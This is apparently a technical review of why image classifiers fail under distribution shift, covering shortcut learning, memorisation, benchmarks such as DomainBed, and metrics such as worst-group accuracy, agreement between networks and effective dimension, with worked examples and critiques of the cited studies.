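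Some of CLIP's robustness is real, though. On ObjectNet, ImageNetV2 and a third set of difficult photographs, the model trained only on photographs had the same effective robustness as the others. Web photographs probably include more odd angles and cluttered rooms than ImageNet does, so even these test sets may be less of a shift for CLIP than for models trained on ImageNet. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. The photographs evidently taught the models features that could be used for renditions, but the models had to train on some renditions to use those features well. This resembles the weak version of the claim, although the researchers trained the whole model on the renditions, not just the last layer.

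### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and combines them by attention, usually after adding an encoding of each patch's position. If convolution were the main cause of failures under shift, transformers should fail less than convolutional networks trained in the same way.

Suhail, Goel and Sethi found the opposite for one kind of shortcut in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)* (AAAI, 2026). They pasted a white 4 × 4 pixel square into the training images of four small datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, at a position that depended on the class. All the networks were almost perfect on test images with the square and much worse without it. Convolutional networks lost the least accuracy, plain fully connected networks lost more, and transformers lost the most.

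The shortcut consists entirely of position, which convolutional networks with shared weights and pooling are poorly suited to detecting. Transformers without positional encodings did much better than those with them and came close to convolutional networks. (The paper's abstract describes those without encodings as more susceptible, which contradicts its results.) A texture shortcut might well produce a different ranking.

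Another weakness of the measure is that a transformer trained from scratch on a small dataset is often less accurate than a convolutional network even when there is no shortcut. If the transformer could reach only 75% on clean CIFAR-10 images, removing the square would lower its accuracy by about 25 points even if it had learned everything it could about the objects. Comparing each network with a copy trained without squares would correct for this. Neither the abstract nor the longer preprint, *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (Suhail and Sethi, 2025), describes matching the networks in size.

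The experiment is more useful as evidence about memorisation. The square agreed with the label in every training image, so there were no exceptions to memorise, and the networks still came to rely on it. Suhail and Sethi also report that reliance grew with longer training and larger learning rates. Barsbey and colleagues had found that large learning rates have the opposite effect, but their explanation depends on training images that contradict the shortcut. This experiment had no such images, so the two results are compatible.

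The odd-one-out task allows a fairer test of overall shape. Transformers trained on ImageNet labels had no clear advantage over convolutional networks, and one standard model, ViT-B, did worse than a ResNet-50. But the same transformer design reached 93.7%, above the human score, when trained as a masked autoencoder, which reconstructs an image after most of its patches have been hidden. Wen and colleagues found that supervised transformers lose information about where each patch came from in their later layers. A masked autoencoder needs this information to put missing patches back in the right place.

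A high score on this task shows that a network's features encode the layout, but a classifier built on those features might not use it. Still, one architecture scored very differently when trained in two different ways, which suggests that the training task matters more here than the choice between convolution and attention.

### DomainBed

Many researchers have designed training methods for new domains, often adding a loss term meant to make features or predictions consistent across the training domains. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) tested how much these methods improve on ERM when all are compared under the same conditions. Their benchmark, DomainBed, combines seven datasets, including PACS and camera-trap pictures from *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. For each dataset, a network trains on all domains but one and is tested on the remaining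 domain.

"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" compared methods using the same network architecture, the same data augmentation and the same number of randomly chosen settings for each. It also specified which images a researcher may use to choose between settings, because using images from the test domain gives away information about that domain. No method beat carefully tuned ERM by more than about one point on average. The methods tested included GroupDRO and invariant risk minimisation, the method introduced in the paper with the cow and camel example.

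GroupDRO succeeded on CelebA but did not stand out in DomainBed. In CelebA, the worst group also appears in the training set, so giving it more weight teaches the network about the kind of images it will be tested on. In DomainBed, the test domain is new, and reweighting the training images cannot supply examples of it.

Later methods achieved modest gains. In *SWAD*, Cha and colleagues (2021) averaged a network's weights over many training steps and stopped collecting them once the loss on validation images began to rise. This improved on the previous best result by an average of 1.6 points over five of the datasets. The largest gain from Netrapalli's methods was about the same. Stopping before the validation loss rises may limit memorisation, but averaging weights has other effects too, so further tests are needed to show whether SWAD's gain comes from less memorisation.

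Training and test domains also overlap in DomainBed. Most of its networks are pretrained on ImageNet, so a domain of photographs isn't new to them. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that in several domains of DomainNet, DomainBed's largest dataset, at least 5% of the images are in the wrong style. Scores on such benchmarks probably overstate how well networks cope with unfamiliar styles.

### Data, architecture or memorisation?

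The evidence for changing the training data is the strongest of the three, because the best experiments changed the images and kept the network and the loss the same. Replacing some photographs with renditions raised accuracy on renditions by 18.5 points, while the local-prediction penalty added one point on ImageNet-Sketch. Training on more combinations of category and viewpoint also helped, even when the number of images stayed constant.

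Architecture also has clear effects, but most of the ones found here concern position. Anti-aliasing makes a network's output depend less on where an object is, and positional encodings make it easier for a network to exploit a square in a particular place. When Madan and colleagues placed handwritten digits in different parts of an image, a ResNet-18 recognised digits in unfamiliar places only if it kept its final pooling step. The main exception to this pattern is the advantage of separate networks.

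Memorisation may still play a part in failures that better data reduce. In the linear models, a classifier stops relying mainly on the shortcut once there are too many exceptions to memorise easily. Adding renditions or unusual viewpoints to a training set could work in the same way. The white squares show that a network can adopt a shortcut without memorising exceptions, but not what happens when exceptions exist.

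The memorisation scores that Feldman and Zhang estimated for ImageNet could help test whether networks fit renditions as individual exceptions. If at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training images are renditions, there are more than 5,000 of them, and photographic texture is a poor guide to their class. If networks fit them as exceptions, their scores should be much higher than those of photographs from the same classes, and training on more renditions should lower the scores.

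## Metrics that go beyond average test accuracy

A network that scores 95% on average can still misclassify most cows on sand, so average test accuracy gives little warning of failure under distribution shift. Effective robustness gives more, but it requires a labelled test set from the new distribution, and memorisation scores require hundreds of training runs. Researchers have proposed several other metrics, which differ in what they need:

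| Metric | Group labels | Images from the new distribution | Labels for those images | Access to the network's inner values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | Yes | No | No | No |
| Agreement between networks | No | Yes | No | No |
| Shared-structure validation sets | No | No | No | Yes |
| Path-based class separation | No | Only to measure a shift | Only to measure a shift | Yes |
| Decision pattern shift | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
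| Effective dimension | No | No | No | Yes |
| Training–test distance | No | Yes | Yes | No |

A metric can be useful in practice without showing why a network fails. To help determine whether memorisation is to blame, it would have to distinguish memorised exceptions from shortcuts and from gaps in the training data.

### Choosing settings by worst-group accuracy

Worst-group accuracy is the most common metric for robustness to spurious correlations, according to the survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024). Researchers also use it to choose settings such as the learning rate and when to stop training. They train a network with each combination of settings, measure its accuracy on every group of validation images, and keep the network with the highest accuracy on its worst group.

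This metric comes with a guarantee. If a shift changes only the groups' shares $q_g$ of the test images, then

$$\text{acc} = \sum_g q_g\, \text{acc}_g \ \ge\ \min_g \text{acc}_g$$

so a network with a worst-group accuracy of 88% will stay at or above 88% under any new mix of the same groups, apart from sampling error. The guarantee doesn't cover spurious features that nobody has labelled, or a new hospital whose images belong to none of the groups. GroupDRO, which trains for the worst group directly, didn't stand out on DomainBed's new domains.

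*Out of Spuriousity* (2024) reports two related metrics. Minority-group accuracy always uses the group with the fewest training images, whereas the worst group can differ between training methods. The unbiased accuracy gap is the accuracy on the ordinary test set minus the accuracy on a test set where the spurious feature doesn't predict the label. For the cow and camel network in the first section, these accuracies are 95% and 74.5%, so the gap is 20.5 points.

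Without group labels, researchers often choose networks by average validation accuracy, which can favour the shortcut. In the earlier comparison of cow and camel networks, they would select the one that uses only the background. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024) reports that choosing networks this way on CelebA substantially lowered worst-group results, and many methods that infer groups did worse than ERM. Part of those methods' published gains therefore came from using group labels to choose the network. Memorisation-aware training held up much better, losing less than a point on Waterbirds and CelebA when its validation images had no group labels.

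Researchers can also estimate the missing labels. *Spread Spurious Attribute* (2022) uses a small set of images labelled for both class and spurious feature to estimate the spurious feature in the rest. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) needs no group labels. It uses the predictions of an ERM network to split the validation images into two "environments" in which the network's features relate to the labels as differently as possible. It then divides each environment by class and selects the network whose lowest accuracy on any of the resulting parts is highest. The mix of true groups shifted by 28.7% on average between the inferred environments, enough to make this selection rule workable.

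Estimated groups contain errors, and even a low error rate can swamp a small group. Suppose that 460 of 500 cows stand on grass and 40 on sand. Network A classifies 99% of the cows on grass correctly and 40% of those on sand, while network B scores 90% and 60%. If some backgrounds have the wrong label, the measured accuracies for "cows on sand" become:

| Backgrounds mislabelled | Cows in the group that are really on sand | Network A | Network B |
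|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 of 40 | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| 10% | 36 of 82 | 73.1% | 76.8% |
| 20% | 32 of 124 | 83.8% | 82.3% |

With 10% of backgrounds mislabelled, B's lead shrinks from 20 points to less than 4. With 20% mislabelled, the metric picks the wrong network.

### Agreement between networks

Unlabelled images from a new hospital or camera are usually much easier to get than labelled ones. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) showed how to estimate accuracy from the unlabelled images by comparing the predictions of several networks. The agreement of two networks is the share of images they assign to the same class, whether or not that class is correct.

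The group measured accuracy and agreement for hundreds of networks on more than 20 shifts. Where the networks' accuracies on old and new images lay close to a straight line on the probit scale, so did the agreements between pairs of networks. The two lines also had nearly the same slope $a$ and intercept $b$:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{new}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{old}}) + b$$

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{agr}_{\text{new}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{agr}_{\text{old}}) + b$$

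Researchers can therefore fit the line to agreements, which need no labels, and use it to predict accuracies. On CIFAR-10.1, the agreements give $a$ = 0.857 and $b$ = −0.205. For a network with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the predicted accuracy is $\Phi(0.857 \times 1.645 - 0.205)$ = 88.6%. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.9%.

A refined version, ALine-D, also uses how much each particular pair of networks agrees. Writing $z$ for an accuracy or agreement on the probit scale, it assumes for networks $h$ and $h'$ that

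$$\frac{z_{\text{new}}(h) + z_{\text{new}}(h')}{2} = z^{\text{agr}}_{\text{new}} + a\left(\frac{z_{\text{old}}(h) + z_{\text{old}}(h')}{2} - z^{\text{agr}}_{\text{old}}\right)$$

Only the two accuracies on the left are unknown. With at least three networks, there are enough such equations to solve for each network's accuracy. The table compares the average error of these estimates, in percentage points, with that of ATC, an earlier method based on how often a network's confidence exceeds a threshold. $R^2$ measures how closely the agreements follow a line, with 1 being a perfect fit:

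| Shift | $R^2$ of the agreements | Error of ALine-D | Error of ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10.2 (another new test set) | 0.996 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Satellite images | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Camera traps | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 |

Baek and colleagues put the error at no more than 2 points where the agreements follow a line, but the error on CIFAR-10.2 is clearly larger. A poor fit is a useful sign that the method's estimates may be unreliable, and on this evidence it would have flagged both the camera traps and the tumour slides. The method doesn't require many separate training runs. With only snapshots from the training of one network, its average error was 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2.

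The agreement line is an observed regularity, and nobody has proved that it must hold. A shared shortcut could break it. Two networks that classify entirely by background will agree on every image. If all the new images show cows on a beach, their accuracy falls to 0% while their agreement stays at 100%, so agreement on unlabelled images wouldn't reveal the failure. Real networks don't follow a shortcut so uniformly, but ERM tends to lead them towards the same easy features. Memorised details should be easier to detect by measuring agreement, since networks trained on random labels disagree strongly about new images.

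### Validation sets made from training images

Chaibub Neto designed a test for memorisation itself, to be run after ordinary training with true labels. It uses "shared-structure" validation sets, which are slightly damaged copies of the training images. His procedure has four steps:

1. Train the network as usual, then copy every training image and shuffle 5% or 10% of its pixels.
2. Record the values of the network's last hidden layer for the original images and for the damaged copies.
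3. Train a simple classifier (a random forest) on the values for the originals with their true labels, and test it on the copies.
4. Shuffle the labels, train a new classifier on the values for the originals, and test it on the copies with the same shuffled labels. Repeat this 100 times.

No general rule can predict shuffled labels. If the classifiers in the last step still beat guessing, the network's features must contain enough detail about individual images to match a damaged copy with its original. Chaibub Neto interprets the possible results as follows:

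| Accuracy with shuffled labels | Accuracy with true labels | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Above guessing | Higher still | Learned and memorised |
| Above guessing | About the same | Memorised only |
| At guessing | Above guessing | Learned only |
| At guessing | At guessing | Neither |

He applied the test to small networks that told pullovers from coats. Dropout reduced memorisation, as did adding layers to the fully connected networks. The convolutional networks seemed to memorise more than the fully connected ones, yet they were more accurate on new images. Among the fully connected networks, those that memorised less were no more accurate. These results count against a simple rule that more memorisation means worse generalisation, although he tested the networks only on new images from the same dataset.

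However, the test counts too much as learning. When he replaced every picture with random noise, it still classified the networks as having "learned and memorised", although their accuracy on new noise stayed at 50%. Noise contains no rule that could carry over to new examples, so the high accuracy with true labels must reflect memorised labels. The same could happen with photographs, so a result of "learned" doesn't show that a network has found core features. The amount of memorisation measured also depends on how many pixels are shuffled, so the test can compare networks but can't determine how much any one of them has memorised.

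### Paths through the final layer

In *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Khaitan and Banerjee (2026) suggest that a robust network should use clearly different connections for different classes. They examine a fully connected layer, where each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. Instead of looking only at the sum, they keep each product of a weight and an activation:

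$$N_{ij} = w_{ij}\, a_j$$

Suppose that one output has weights 2, −1, 0.5 and 1, and that its four inputs have activations 3, 1, 2 and 0. The products are 6, −1, 1 and 0, with a sum of 6. The next step marks the significant connections. With $n$ inputs, the paper's formula is

$$S_{ij} = 1 \ \text{ if } \ |N_{ij}| > n \sum_k N_{ik}, \ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

In the example, the threshold is 4 × 6 = 24, so no connection is significant, not even the one that provides most of the output. Dividing by $n$ instead would give a threshold of 1.5, and only that connection would be significant. Division would also fit the paper's description of an untrained layer, in which most connections are significant, so the printed formula may contain an error. With either formula, a negative sum makes the threshold negative, and every connection then counts as significant.

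For each class, the method records the share $p_{ij}$ of images in which a connection is significant. This gives a Bernoulli distribution (the distribution of a biased coin) for every connection. The separation between classes $A$ and $B$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

$$\text{KL}(A \,\|\, B) = \sum_{i,j} \left[ p^A_{ij} \log \frac{p^A_{ij}}{p^B_{ij}} + (1 - p^A_{ij}) \log \frac{1 - p^A_{ij}}{1 - p^B_{ij}} \right]$$

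A connection that is significant for 90% of penguins and 20% of cheeseburgers contributes 1.15, while one that is significant for 90% of both contributes nothing. The method also calculates each class's entropy, which is low when its images nearly all use the same connections. The published values are small enough that they are probably averages per connection:

| Network | Separation, ImageNet | Entropy, ImageNet | Separation, ImageNet-R | Entropy, ImageNet-R |
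|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3, untrained | 0.0081 | 0.0426 | 0.0260 | 0.0329 |
| InceptionV3, random labels | 0.0115 | 0.0234 | 0.0058 | 0.0260 |
| InceptionV3, true labels | 0.3650 | 0.2993 | 0.0635 | 0.2646 |
| ResNet-50, true labels | 0.2271 | 0.4582 | 0.0776 | 0.5765 |
| ViT-B/32 (a transformer), true labels | 0.1211 | 0.1552 | 0.0335 | 0.1909 |

Training on true labels increased InceptionV3's class separation about 45-fold, while training on random labels hardly changed it. Khaitan and Banerjee say that training on true labels markedly lowered class entropy, but in their own figures it rises from 0.0426 to 0.2993. They treat low entropy as a sign of robustness, and by that standard the network trained on random labels would be the most robust of the three InceptionV3 networks.

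Distinguishing random-label training from normal training is an easy test, since ordinary test accuracy does it too. A useful diagnostic would have to rank normally trained networks by how well they perform under a shift, but the paper doesn't compare its values with accuracy on ImageNet-R. The ranking also depends on the value used. InceptionV3 has the highest separation on ImageNet, but ResNet-50 has the highest on ImageNet-R. InceptionV3 keeps the smallest share of its separation on ImageNet-R (17%, compared with 34% for ResNet-50 and 28% for the transformer).

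The CIFAR-10 results are more encouraging for separation, which fell further under the larger shift. A small convolutional network had a separation of 0.282 on CIFAR-10, 0.193 on the closely matched CIFAR-10.1 and 0.116 on images from another dataset. But the proportion of significant connections, which the paper also links to robustness, gave inconsistent results. Random labels made InceptionV3's final layer denser than true labels did, whereas they produced the sparsest pattern in the small network's second-last layer. Khaitan and Banerjee suggest that the ideal level of sparsity lies between two extremes. They would need to test this explanation on other networks.

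The method covers only fully connected layers, and the only such layer in a ResNet-50 is the final classifier. It therefore can't be used to examine the convolutional layers, where Feldman and Zhang located most memorisation. It also can't distinguish a network that never learned core features from one whose final layer uses them poorly.

### Decision pattern shift

Deng and colleagues examine the last convolutional features instead. For an image $x$ of class $c$, they measure how much each channel $k$ contributes to the score for that class:

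$$p_k(x) = w_k \cdot \text{mean}(A^k)$$

Here $A^k$ is the channel's feature map and $w_k$ is the average slope of the class score with respect to the values in that map. The list of contributions is the image's decision pattern. Its shift is one minus the cosine similarity with the average pattern $\bar{p}$ of the training images in the same class:

$$\text{DPS}(x) = 1 - \cos\big(p(x), \bar{p}\big)$$

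If the average pattern over three channels is (3, 4, 0), an image with the pattern (4, 3, 0) has a shift of 0.04. An image with the pattern (3, 0, 4), for which the network relies on the third channel instead of the second, has a shift of 0.64.

Across three datasets and several convolutional networks, the shift of single test images correlated with their excess loss over the training average, with coefficients of at least 0.78. Some of this correlation follows from the definitions. The contributions add up to approximately the score for the true class, and the loss depends directly on that score. If $\bar{P}$ is the probability that corresponds to the average score, then for small deviations

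$$\text{loss}(x) \approx -\log \bar{P} - (1 - \bar{P}) \sum_k \big(p_k(x) - \bar{p}_k\big)$$

The cosine doesn't depend on the overall size of the contributions, so the two quantities aren't identical, but we should expect them to be correlated. A simpler measure based only on the channels' activations correlated about as strongly with the loss.

The metric also needs the true label of every test image, because it uses the contributions to the true class. Anyone who has those labels can calculate accuracy directly. Deng and colleagues hope the method can warn of failures in advance, but for that it would have to use the predicted class, and the reported correlations don't show how well that would work.

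The metric may be more useful for distinguishing between kinds of failure. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the shifts increased steadily as the corruptions did more damage. On coloured digits, where the network had learned colour as a shortcut, the shifts formed several separate peaks, apparently because each colour activated its own set of channels. Such peaks could help identify shortcuts if they also appeared in other datasets, but this result comes from a single artificial one. Memorised wrong labels weakened the metric. When Deng and colleagues gave 20% of CIFAR-100's training images random labels, the metric's correlation with excess loss fell from 0.930 to 0.855 because the average training pattern was no longer a reliable reference.

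### Effective dimension

The next metric doesn't require any images from the new distribution. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, treat the final features of all images in a class as a cloud of points. They ask how many dimensions a linear classifier needs to separate the clouds. More exactly, $N_{\text{crit}}$ is the smallest number of dimensions for which the clouds remain separable at least half the time after a random projection. For $P$ classes, it is

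$$N_{\text{crit}} = \frac{P \cdot D}{\Psi\,(1 + R^{-2})}$$

The effective dimension $D$ and the effective radius $R$ describe the spread of each cloud, giving more weight to the points that matter most for classification. The utility $\Psi$ lies between 0 and 1 and is low when the network has compressed the clouds more than is needed to separate them. For two classes with $R$ = 1, $\Psi$ = 0.9 and $D$ = 10, the classifier needs about 11 dimensions, and halving $D$ halves that number.

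A lower effective dimension makes the training classes easier to separate, but in the experiments it was associated with worse results on new classes. A network that represents cows and camels with very few features may have discarded the features it would need to recognise a giraffe.

The group trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with many combinations of learning rate, weight penalty and random seed. They then froze the features and trained a new linear classifier on them for the classes of CIFAR-100. The conference poster by Chou and colleagues gives these correlations with accuracy on the new classes:

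| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Effective dimension on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| VGG | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| MobileNet | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

All the networks classified more than 99% of their training images correctly, but their features differed greatly in how useful they were for new classes. Near-perfect training accuracy evidently doesn't determine which features the inner layers contain.

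Chou and colleagues then tested the indicators on networks they hadn't used to develop them, which few of the other studies here did. The PyTorch library offers two versions of ImageNet weights for many architectures, the second with higher ImageNet accuracy. They used effective dimension and utility to predict which version would do better on nine other datasets, such as flowers, cars and skin images. For the 14 architectures in the paper's results table, the predictions were right in 92 of 126 cases, or 73%. They compare this with 37% for choosing the version with higher ImageNet accuracy, but that figure appears to cover all 20 architectures examined, including those for which the indicators were inconclusive. On the same 126 cases, choosing by ImageNet accuracy would have been right about 32% of the time, so the indicators' advantage was slightly larger than reported.

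The indicators were more accurate for convolutional networks (80 of 99 predictions correct) than for vision transformers (12 of 27). But the cases aren't independent, because eight of the 11 convolutional architectures belong to one family, RegNet. The test may partly have repeated the same comparison between an older way of training and a newer one.

The larger problem for this report's question is that the new datasets contained new classes, and the networks were given a new classifier for each dataset. A network that has to recognise a familiar class in a new setting, such as a cow on a beach, must use its original classifier. When the group tested CIFAR-10 networks on corrupted images of the same classes, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor, and the link with effective dimension didn't hold. They suggest that a low dimension reflects reliance on a few shortcut features, but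 they didn't test this on data with a known shortcut.

### Distance between training and test data

All the metrics so far assess a network after training. Jiang, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Behavior Assessment of CNNs Using a Data-Domain Sampling Regime*, looked at the data instead. They trained convolutional networks to look at a bar chart and estimate the ratio of a shorter bar to a taller one. Because they generated the charts themselves, they could control exactly which ratios or bar heights appeared in training. They chose the training values in four ways and always used the same test values for comparison. With 24 different heights in training, the average errors in the estimated ratio were:

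| Training heights | Average error |
|---|---|
| Spread as widely as possible | 0.015 |
| Chosen at random | 0.027 |
| As far as possible from the test heights | 0.042 |
| The smallest half only | 0.059 |

Networks trained only on small values did well on test values within that range, but their errors grew almost linearly outside it. Spreading out the training values mattered most when there were few of them. With only three ranges of ratios in training, the average error was 0.073 for widely spread values and 0.146 for random ones.

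A single number summarised most of these differences. For each test value $t_j$, the group found the nearest training value $s_i$ and averaged the distances over all $m$ test values:

$$d = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \min_i |t_j - s_i|$$

For test ratios of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the average distance to the nearest training ratio is 0.1 when training on 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and 0.225 when training on 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Over 80 training runs each, this distance had a correlation of 0.98 with the error when the researchers varied the ratios and 0.94 when they varied the heights. The correlation was 0.97 in two other tasks, counting cells in simulated microscope images and counting nodes in network diagrams.

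They also compared the networks with people. They gave 63 participants the chart task for ratios, and for heights they used results from 50 people in an earlier study by Talbot and colleagues. Networks trained on a broad random sample of heights had an average error of 0.019, compared with 0.058 for people in the earlier study. Networks trained only on the smaller heights did slightly worse than people. Whether networks do better than people can therefore depend on the training data, which also matters when interpreting measures such as shape bias.

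These failures can occur without a shortcut or memorised exceptions. The networks were accurate near the values they had trained on and inaccurate far from them, as the rival explanation from training data predicts. That explanation is easy to test with bar charts because one known number determines the correct answer. For photographs, researchers would have to decide how to measure the distance between two images. If they used a network's own features, a cow on sand might appear close to the camels in the training set, and the metric would not predict that the network would misclassify it.
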